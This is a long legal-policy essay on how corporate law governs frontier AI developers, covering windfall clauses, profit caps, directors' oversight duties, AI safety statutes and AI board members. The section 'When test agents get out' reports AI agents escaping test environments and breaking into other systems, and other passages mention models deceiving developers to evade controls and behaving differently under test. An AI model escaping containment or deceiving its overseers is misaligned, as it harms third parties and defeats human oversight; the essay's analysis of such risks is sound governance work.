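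Timing could have the same effect. Tallarita notes that stock market investors discount the future at around 7% a year, while most experts would discount climate damage at 1% to 3%. A fund with 1% of the world economy would pay $809 million in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2150 if it used a rate of 2%, but only about $2 million at 7%. An AI catastrophe might come much sooner, which would make the gap smaller, but the choice of rate could still change the fund's decision. If the harm came five years after the launch, the fund's expected loss of $0.6 billion would be worth about $0.54 billion today at 2%, and the fund would still object. At 7% the loss would be worth about $0.43 billion, and the fund would support the launch.

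Even a perfectly motivated fund would protect its portfolio rather than the public. It would ignore the $40 trillion of harm that falls outside the stock market, including harm to people who own no shares. It might also restrain developers for bad reasons. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that an owner of several competing companies benefits when they all produce less and charge more. An investor with shares in every leading developer might therefore want them to slow down because it reduces danger, or because it keeps prices high.

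So diversified shareholders are at best a weak restraint on AI developers, and hardly restrain most of them at all. Laster argues that state corporate law is "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities" and that governments should regulate them directly. Company law can support such rules, because Delaware directors may not knowingly break a binding safety rule and pay the fine, even if the profits would exceed it. Tallarita came to a similar view of AI after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Board Agenda reported in December 2023 that Tallarita thought corporate governance could help during a transition but could not replace public control of catastrophic risks.

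### Sharing out extreme profits

Another response to the imbalance is to give the public some of the gains. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits reach a substantial share of the world's output. The money would go to broadly useful causes, such as supporting people who lose their jobs to AI.

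O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) had sketched a scale for such a clause in an earlier paper. It works like an income tax:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice donated |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one hypothetical example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes 1% of its earnings between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, which is $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion, for a total of about $488 billion a year.

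O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors would not betray their shareholders by agreeing to give away $488 billion a year from enormous future profits, because courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. If the company has only a 1% chance of ever earning such profits, and discounts the future at 10% a year, they put the expected cost today at about $650 million. (Discounting the payments from 2060 in the ordinary way gives nearer $1 billion.) The company might get that back through better relations with employees, customers and governments, so the business judgment rule should protect the decision. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to share options. When Facebook granted Zuckerberg options in 2005, nobody knew that they would later produce a pre-tax gain of more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for a company valued at $100 million earlier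 that year.

The argument works for a company that signs early, but it weakens as the company succeeds. A board that put the chance of a windfall at 20% would be giving away twenty times as much on average, and even more if it expected the windfall before 2060. The directors of an ordinary company would then need a much better business reason to sign. A public benefit corporation's directors could sign late more safely, because they are allowed to openly give up profit to benefit the public.

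The clause may also be hard to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company could use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or simply refuse, and *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* raises doubts about what an English court could order. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that taxes might be better than a private promise, but they argue that the clause requires only the consent of individual companies and that the money can cross borders.

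OpenAI adopted a stricter version of the same idea in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm with capped investor returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. In May 2025, as Latsonas recounts, Altman told employees that OpenAI would replace this "complex capped-profit" arrangement with ordinary stock. The company said it needed a simpler structure to raise the capital that AI requires. Altman also argued that a cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many. That is a slightly odd reason to drop the cap, because if competition makes extreme profits unlikely, keeping it should cost investors little.

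The 2025 recapitalisation replaced the cap on investors' returns with a 26% stake for the nonprofit, which gives the nonprofit much less if OpenAI's payouts are extremely large but more if they are moderate. As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times their investment, so that the first $1 trillion of payouts went to them. If OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, compared with $1.3 trillion from its stake. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, compared with $260 billion from its stake.

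Anthropic has not capped its investors' returns but, as ABC News reports, it has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit. At the listing price, 5% is worth about $70 billion. The fund will receive something even if Anthropic never earns a windfall, but the fund's percentage won't rise if profits become enormous. The founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

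### Who gets the money and how much risk is taken

None of these arrangements would stop the early launch in the example. If a clause took 20% of the $50 billion gain, shareholders would still have $40 billion to set against an expected loss of $1 billion. The clause would have to take 98% before shareholders no longer expected to profit from the launch. A profit cap can take that much, but only from investors who have already reached it. If the catastrophe happens, there are no profits to share with its victims.

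A charity that owns shares may even want the launch. Anthropic's fund would gain $2.5 billion from a $50 billion rise in the company's value, as would any other holder of 5%. The founders' promise makes them personally less wealthy, but someone who hopes to give away a fortune still benefits from having a larger one. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a windfall clause could make AI races worse by changing what chief executives compete for.

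There is one way in which sharing profits might reduce risk. The developer in the example acts alone, whereas real developers may cut corners because they are afraid of losing to a rival. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model such a race. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. More safety slows it down. When everyone knows everyone's abilities, and the leader's advantage is smaller than the companies' enmity, the winner's safety is:

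safety = lead ÷ enmity

"Lead" is how far the most capable company is ahead of the next. "Enmity" measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

If all the companies promise to donate part of the prize, losing becomes less painful, because some of the winner's money goes to causes the losers also value. Suppose they pledge half of it and regard donations as 20% as bad as a disaster. In the model, this multiplies enmity by (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.56, which reduces it to 0.33. Safety rises to 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%.

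The result depends on the pledges being large and every rival joining. With the same figures, a pledge of 20% raises safety only to 0.6, and one of 5% raises it to about 0.52. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once all competitors have signed, and find that companies would often gain by joining. They also assume that a disaster hurts every company equally and that the winner honours its pledge. OpenAI's cap and Anthropic's pledge each bound only one company, so neither did much to reduce rivals' incentive to race.

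## The duty to monitor AI risk, and how a board learns what its models can do

Directors of a frontier AI developer hear about most dangers from the people who build and sell its models. Delaware law addresses this problem with the duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to set up a way of learning about the company's central risks and to respond to the warnings that reach them. Shareholders who sue for breach of this duty usually lose, but their chances are best when directors ignored signs that the company was breaking the law. New AI safety statutes therefore matter to boards.

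### How the duty developed

For decades, Delaware directors could mostly assume that employees were honest. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's Supreme Court held that directors did not need a "system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, had paid doctors for research and consulting. Some of those doctors referred patients to the company, and federal law bans payments for referring Medicare patients. When a grand jury indicted Caremark in 1994, shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the employees involved. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all.

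Allen reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without timely information, so directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. They can decide how detailed it should be, and only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight makes them liable. Caremark's board had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and legal advice that the contracts were lawful. Allen called the claims extremely weak and approved a settlement that gave the company promises of closer supervision and paid the shareholders' lawyers $869,000.

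The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The bank's directors won, but the court set out two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

- They utterly fail to put any reporting system or controls in place.
- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings.

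The court also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for breaching it.

Courts usually dismissed oversight claims early until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which makes only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in its plants killed three people, and the company recalled every product and laid off over a third of its workers. The court let the case proceed on allegations that the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for hearing about contamination, and that managers received warnings that never reached the directors.

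The directors pointed out that Blue Bell dealt with food regulators and that managers briefed the board on operations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains the court's answer that nominal compliance with regulations doesn't show that the board itself monitors safety. An analysis on JD Supra adds that the managers chose whether their briefings covered food safety, and that the court thought leaving this to them would make the board's duty a "chimera". An AI company would have the same weakness if its chief executive briefed the board on "research progress" and could choose whether to include alarming test results.

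The Boeing case involved both kinds of breach. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes, Lion Air's in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' in March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no way of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and that it ignored warnings between the two crashes. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled that they had adequately alleged both, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). JD Supra reports that the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

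Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources at McDonald's, had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Laster held that officers must gather information about their own areas and report serious warnings to the chief executive and the board. If a warning is egregious enough, an officer may have to report it even when it concerns someone else's area. By the same logic, a head of security who learns that AI agents are leaving their test environment has a legal duty to tell their superiors, and a head of research who hears about it may have the same duty.

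### Why plaintiffs seldom win

Allen called oversight claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were neglecting their job. A weak reporting system or a slow response is not enough. Shareholders also need specific facts at the start of the case, before they can question anyone under oath, and usually have to explain why the board can't decide for itself whether to sue.

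Any serious response to a warning will normally defeat an oversight claim, even if it does not succeed. Five weeks after the ruling on Fairhurst, Laster dismissed the claim against the directors of McDonald's, as The D&O Diary's *Breach of Duty of Oversight Claims Against McDonald's Directors Dismissed* (2023) reports. The directors had known about the harassment, but they had worked with management on new policies and training.

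According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, judges have become more receptive to these claims in recent years. Some settlements are large. Meta's shareholders accused its directors of letting Facebook break a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The case went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day for $190 million, payable to the company.

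Meta, Boeing and Blue Bell all operated under specific legal requirements. Judges are much more reluctant to intervene when a risk is lawful. Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors over enormous losses on subprime mortgages, claiming the board had ignored clear signs of trouble in the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the main claims in 2009. Banks make money by taking risks, and the business judgment rule forbids judges from punishing directors for misjudging one.

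The case of SolarWinds, a software company, is closer to AI. Hackers hid malicious code in its updates and used them to get into its customers' networks. The full board had allegedly gone 26 months without discussing cybersecurity. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the lawsuit in 2022, partly because the company itself had not broken any law and partly because poor oversight by a committee did not amount to bad faith.

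Directors of an AI developer face little risk of liability if they never ask how many translators a new model will put out of work, or whether a data centre will pay for itself. A model that could help someone make a weapon is more like contaminated food or a faulty aircraft. But food and aircraft companies must follow detailed safety rules, and Delaware's courts have not settled whether directors can be liable for ignoring a grave danger that no law covers.

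### What AI safety laws add

Three recent laws give directors more definite requirements to monitor under their duty of oversight, though the laws apply to companies rather than directly to directors.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a board would need to monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether the company follows its own published safety framework and reports critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
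| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Whether the company has and follows a similar framework, and reports incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act (rules for the most capable general-purpose models) | Duties in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Whether the company tests its models, reduces systemic risks, secures the models against theft and reports serious incidents without undue delay |

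SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, when they bring in outside evaluators and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must then do what they have published. Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside team will test whether each major model can help someone make biological weapons, and staff skip the test to meet a launch date. Before 2026, directors who heard about this and did nothing could have called it a business decision, but now they would be ignoring a likely violation of California law.

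This gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework that commits to "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than one that names the test and the threshold for stopping. A board that wanted to know about its risks could still set stricter internal rules, but breaking those rules wouldn't violate the statute.

SB 53 also has gaps. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires a framework only from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A model trained more efficiently can fall below the computing threshold and still be dangerous. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and acts as a presumption, so regulators can also designate a model below it because of what it can do.

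The fines vary even more. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. The fines affect how much an oversight lawsuit can recover, because any damages go to the company to cover its losses. If careless testing harms a thousand strangers but costs the developer only a $1 million fine, shareholders can recover little more than that fine from the directors, and the strangers get nothing from the lawsuit.

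### When test agents get out

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Little is public about what either board knew and when, and there is no sign that directors ignored a warning. The sequence of events is still useful to study, because a board facing it would have received several warnings of different kinds. Shareholders who sued would start by examining the board's minutes.

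In the Boeing case, shareholders had inspected the company's records, and Zurn found it reasonable to infer that favourable information missing from those records "does not exist" (Weil Gotshal, *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, 2021). A court may therefore treat a safety discussion that the board did not record as if it never took place. Weil Gotshal, a law firm that advises large companies, urged directors to document their safety work in a form that shareholders can inspect.

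Before any incident, the minutes should show that directors know the company gives agents access to tools and have asked what separates the tests from the open internet. The minutes should also name the officer responsible and specify which events must go to the board, and how quickly. Without such a rule, managers decide what directors hear, as they did at Blue Bell.

After an agent first escapes during a test, directors need a record of when they learned of it, what the agent reached, whether it still has access and whether anyone has told the owners of the affected systems. They should also record whether similar tests may continue in the meantime, and why. A decision to continue can be defensible. Continuing without one is harder to defend, because the business judgment rule protects only decisions that directors actually made.

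Someone also has to decide whether the company must report the event. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident involve death or injury. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape that hurts nobody might therefore not qualify. The minutes should record who reached that conclusion and on what facts, since the officer who ran the test has an interest in the answer.

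The position in Europe is also unclear. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches a stranger's computer is arguably operating in those conditions, even though nobody planned a real-world test. Both companies have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

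If an AI agent escapes from a test again, or a competitor's agent does, the board has been warned that its safeguards may not work. Directors should ask whether the earlier fix would have stopped the new escape, and get the answer from someone other than the team that built the fix. The legal risk also grows. American computer crime law generally requires intent, and a company that planned a contained test can say it had none. That is harder to argue if the company keeps running the same test after learning that agents escape from it.

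**Regulatory inquiries.** The FTC began an inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By then the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

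At this point a board should record that it has ordered staff to preserve the relevant documents. It should also compare the company's public claims about its safeguards with the incident reports, because consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims. The board would be sensible to give the job to directors who did not approve the original tests.

Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Directors in that position can no longer leave the problem to staff as a technical matter. Their minutes should record a decision on whether agent testing continues, under what conditions and with what budget for containment, as well as any dissenting views and a date for checking whether the changes worked.

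In an oversight case, directors' best defence is usually evidence that they worried about a risk and did something about it. Lawyers still sometimes advise boards to write less, because regulators and plaintiffs may also read the minutes, and a frank record of a director's doubts could embarrass the company.

### Board committees

OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee that can halt a release, but American company law doesn't require one. Fan and Nguyen propose that states require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would be independent directors and experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and other companies. They would recommend a compliance programme to the full board, order periodic audits and, with help from staff and outside experts, keep up with the risks.

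Fan and Nguyen take the idea from the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The comparison is good, although the federal regulation they cite mainly requires companies to disclose whether they have such committees, and stock exchange rules do more to make companies set them up. Fan and Nguyen concede that the committee would cost start-ups money, but they think safety is important enough to justify the expense.

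Finding committee members could be harder than paying them, because few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and many of those have worked for a leading developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association publish a list of candidates, but venture capital investors are among the people the committee is supposed to resist. A state's requirement would also bind only companies incorporated there, so a developer could reincorporate in another state unless several states acted together. And if the committee can only recommend measures, the board can vote them down.

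Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, also favours a specialised committee. Strine, who wrote the Blue Bell opinion as Delaware's chief justice, thinks boards have long given too much work to their audit committees, whose members know about accounts. Strine argues that a company whose main risks are not financial should have a separate committee to oversee legal compliance and how its business affects people. Strine also sees a drawback in the usual demand for independent directors. At 65% of the largest American listed companies, the chief executive is the only director who isn't independent, so boards lack people who currently work in the industry.

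Strine advises directors to see the important AI systems at work and ask for explanations in plain language. Enron shows what can happen when directors don't ask. The energy company had supposedly protected itself against a fall in its own share price through deals with entities whose main asset was Enron stock. The protection would therefore fail when Enron needed it, and any director who asked how it worked would have noticed. A director of an AI developer might similarly ask whether the system that monitors an agent is another copy of the same model.

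Most of Strine's examples concern companies that use AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications. A bank's directors can learn a lot in an afternoon by watching the system from a customer's point of view. Directors of a frontier developer learn less from a demonstration, because the model may not show the abilities that matter most, or nobody may have thought to test for them. These directors would need to know how hard the testers tried to find such abilities, what they didn't test and whether the model behaved differently when it appeared to recognise a test.

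Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that American banks with powerful, independent risk managers before the financial crisis were less exposed to extreme losses during it. But these banks may already have been more cautious, and hired better risk managers for that reason. Silicon Valley Bank had a board risk committee when it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve found that the bank's directors had not received adequate information from management and had not held managers to account.

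### Auditors, outside testers and employees

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes internal audit as another source of the information a committee depends on. In a common model of risk management, the teams that build a product handle its risks day to day, specialist risk staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works. The auditors are employees, but they report to the board and are independent of senior management.

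Internal auditors at an AI developer could trace how the company handled one dangerous ability, without repeating every test. They would ask who chose the threshold, who ran the test, whether the result reached the people deciding on release, and whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing it. Employees could also bring concerns to them. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, and that auditors may be captured by management or lack the skill to recognise a bad practice. Research on ordinary companies is encouraging but indirect. Matthew Ege (2015) found that companies with better internal audit had less misconduct by managers.

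Outside evaluators depend less on the chief executive's goodwill and can report things that a company has missed or played down. For example, the evaluator METR concluded in November 2026 that an Anthropic risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. But the developer usually decides which models an evaluator sees, for how long and with what internal data. A board could take over some of this control by choosing the evaluator itself and receiving the full report at the same time as management.

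A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some of the plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. AI evaluators may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were because they have reputations to protect, but their measurements are much less standardized, which leaves more room for generous interpretation.

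Employees often notice problems first. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found that employees brought to light 17% of the US corporate fraud cases they studied, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main securities regulator. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies whose employees used internal hotlines more went on to face about 7% fewer lawsuits and pay about 20% less in settlements over three years. So a board that sees no complaints should probably worry that employees don't trust the hotline.

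OpenAI's former director Helen Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. A week later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with their boards. SB 53 has since made part of this compulsory. Large developers must have an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the law, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it. The quarterly requirement may be the provision that affects directors most directly, because it makes it very difficult for them to claim later that they were not told of a concern.

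Strine would go further and turn the board's pay committee into a committee on the whole workforce, partly so that employees' worries reach directors. But Strine doesn't expect internal governance to be enough, and also wants companies whose AI harms people to be strictly liable at first. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and not understanding the system would never be an excuse. Strict liability would give directors a strong financial reason to listen when the potential harm is one the company can afford to pay for.

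### Does more paperwork mean better judgment?

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act weakens the case for judges to defer to boards. The business judgment rule rests on the assumption that directors made the decision using their own judgment. If an opaque system effectively made it and the directors merely approved, judges have less reason to defer. The Act requires companies to document risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. It does not regulate boards or change their duties, but Montagnani and Passador expect judges to look for similar evidence before they defer.

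They also warn that these requirements could become what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which checklists and audit trails satisfy a regulator without helping anyone understand the system. The Act can treat a simple program that searches CVs for keywords much like a fully automated hiring platform, so companies may put their effort into forms instead of the riskiest systems. They conclude that deference is justified only if AI informs directors' judgment without replacing it.

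This is mostly a prediction about how judges will rule. It also concerns companies that use AI in areas such as hiring and lending, while frontier developers face different rules under the Act. The business judgment rule never protected a Delaware board's failure to monitor, because Allen distinguished bad decisions from "unconsidered inaction" in 1996.

The Act's paperwork can both protect and expose the directors of a frontier developer. It helps them show that a reporting system exists, which defeats one kind of oversight claim even if the system is mediocre. But each risk assessment or incident report that reaches the board may also serve as a warning, and directors who receive one and do nothing are more exposed to liability than if it had never been written. A 300-page safety report that nobody on the board reads could therefore leave directors worse off in court than a two-page summary.

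## Directors who rely on AI, and companies run largely by AI

Directors usually rely on other people's reports for facts, and Delaware law lets them do so within limits that assume a human wrote the report. AI systems now write or shape many of these reports, both at the companies that build the systems and at the banks, retailers and manufacturers that buy them.

### Good-faith reliance

For more than six decades, Delaware has protected directors who rely on expert advice (Uebler, 2020). Under section 141(e) of the state's corporation law, directors can rely in good faith on the company's records and on what its officers, employees and board committees tell them. They can also rely on anyone else, if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the person's expertise. Directors who meet these conditions are fully protected,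 even if the advice was wrong.

The directors of Trans Union, the railcar-leasing company in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, tried to use this protection, saying they had relied on the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and the finance chief, Donald Romans. But Van Gorkom hardly knew the terms of the agreement he was presenting. Romans had only studied whether the company's cash flow could pay for a buyout at certain prices, not what the company was worth. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the statute covers "good faith, not blind, reliance".

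In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's severance pay, the same court listed ways shareholders can defeat the defence. They can show, for instance, that the directors didn't really rely on the expert, that the question lay outside the expert's field, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly careless, whatever the expert said.

An AI system probably doesn't count as an expert under this law. Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, argues that the statute protects reliance on a "person", and that an AI system is not an officer, employee, committee or expert who can bear responsibility. Every case so far has concerned information that people produced. California's statute lists similar people and committees, and *Does Business Judgement Rule Protect Decisions Based on AI* (National Law Review, 2023) raised the same doubt about it.

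This matters less than it may seem, because an officer can present a system's analysis to the board as the officer's own report. An officer who has checked the analysis and can answer questions about it gives the directors a report they can rely on. An officer who forwards it unread is in Van Gorkom's position. A director who privately consults a chatbot gets no special protection, but consulting it doesn't breach any duty. The business judgment rule still applies, and most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness.

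Directors also have to keep checking that their trust in an AI system is reasonable. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns that a board that hands over all oversight of an AI system and never revisits the decision may get little protection from section 141(e). Failing to recheck is a bigger problem with software than with human advisers. For example, if a bank's directors approve a fraud-detection tool after careful tests and the vendor replaces the model inside it six months later, the directors would be relying on tests of a model the bank no longer uses.

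Directors don't need to understand the mathematics behind the AI systems they rely on. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), the duty of oversight only requires a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise those systems. This standard is lenient. Mojica imagines that Caremark, the health care company, had an AI system that caught only 40% of possible illegal payments to doctors. Its directors might still have escaped liability, because they had a system and had not utterly failed to monitor.

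### From adviser to manager

The simplest use of AI on a board is to inform directors. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) describes an experiment at the Austrian company Giesswein, where researchers brought AI into executive meetings. The AI was more useful for slowing the discussion down and prompting executives to consider alternatives than for its answers. Such a system has no legal status of its own, and the directors remain responsible for what they do with it.

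An AI system can also attend board meetings. In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), a large listed investment company in Abu Dhabi, gave a system called Aiden Insight a board seat as a "non-voting observer" (IHC, 2024). It first attended a meeting that May. A human observer is usually an investor's representative who can listen and speak but has no vote and none of a director's duties. Unlike a human, an AI observer can't sign a confidentiality agreement or be held responsible for breaking one, and it may leave a searchable record of everything directors said. In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso advise boards to decide in advance how long such tools keep data, because plaintiffs may later demand it.

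Kazakhstan's state holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. The company's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member". SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions, according to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025). The board also has seven human members, so if everyone attends, SKAI's vote can affect the outcome only when the human members split four to three.

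SKAI's legal status is doubtful. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes Kazakhstan's company law, under which a board member "may only be a natural person", meaning a human being. The fund told a shareholders' association that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board, but that provision covers who chooses directors, not who is eligible. Kazakh directors also can't delegate their functions, yet a person has to upload SKAI's documents and sign any postal ballot for it. The fund itself seems slightly unsure of SKAI's status. It notified the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI only as a member and counts only four people as independent.

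Ospanov advises investors to get written promises that they will be compensated if a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part. But the law allows only shareholders and any director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision to ask a court to annul it, and the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

The fund had promised that SKAI would make its governance more transparent. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that investigators detained the fund's chief executive in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and that the president then demanded an overhaul of the fund. These events are weak evidence against SKAI, because the alleged conduct may never have come before the board.

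SKAI could not sit on a Delaware board because every director there must be a natural person. Britain requires at least one human director, as Bana and Julka note, and a company can serve alongside that person. Software still can't be a director in Britain because British law doesn't recognise it as a legal person of any kind.

Directors can still delegate a great deal to software. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a board manage the company itself or direct others who do. But the board must keep its power to supervise and intervene, and the law reserves some decisions to it, such as approving a merger agreement. Delaware directors can't vote by proxy, so they can't give their votes to a machine, though they can vote the way it recommends every time.

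An AI system could in practice manage a company. For example, an online retailer's system might set prices, choose suppliers, hire contractors and draft the board's papers, while its three directors meet for twenty minutes each quarter and approve everything. Such a company is unlikely to disclose this, because its directors would be admitting that they had stopped doing their job. Legally, the system would still be only a tool and the directors would be in charge. In Britain, another company that controlled the system could arguably count as a shadow director, meaning one whose instructions the official directors usually follow.

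In *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Michael Siebecker fears an "accountability vacuum" when opaque systems make decisions with little human involvement. That phrase is a little too strong for the retailer, which is still liable for its contracts and for much of the harm it causes. The gap is in the directors' personal liability. Shareholders would have to prove bad faith, and directors who sincerely trusted a system that had worked well for years may only have been lazy.

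### Could directors have a duty to use AI?

Directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them. If an AI system could give a board much better information at little cost, a board that ignored it might one day count as uninformed. Board Agenda's *Boards may evolve a duty to use AI* (2023) discussed this possibility. In support of such systems, IHC says that Aiden analysed decades of business data for its first meeting. Directors sometimes have to seek expert support already, as Langenbucher (2024) notes in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, so a duty to consult an AI system would be a fairly small extension.

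Negligence law has a precedent. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The comparison is imperfect because Delaware directors breach their duty of care only through gross negligence, a much lower standard than the tug owners had to meet.

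The argument also holds only if the system is measurably better than the directors. That is possible for narrow tasks that a company repeats thousands of times, such as spotting fraud. Strine wonders whether AI could have noticed that American opioid sales were growing faster than the medical problems that justified them. But a board makes few large decisions, and each is different. Suppose directors are right 60% of the time and a system would be right 70% of the time. A company would need roughly 350 decisions to have a good chance of detecting the difference statistically. If its board made ten such decisions a year, that would take 35 years, and nobody would know how the rejected options would have turned out.

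Bana and Julka cite a study by SAP, which sells AI to businesses, in which 74% of executives had more confidence in AI's business advice than in advice from colleagues or friends. But people can be confident in bad advice, so executives' confidence is no substitute for measuring the quality of the advice.

A board also needs a system that is independent of management. Bafus and colleagues think AI could help by analysing outside data for directors. *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence* similarly considers AI as a remedy for boards that are too close to management. That works only if management doesn't choose the system, write its instructions and select its data. SKAI learned from the fund's own documents and past board decisions, and runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies. Aiden came from the technology company G42, whose chairman also chaired IHC.

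AI vendors have their own interests, so a board shouldn't rely mainly on an AI system for advice about whether to renew the contract with its maker. If the directors of most banks consulted the same model, they might all make the same mistake at once.

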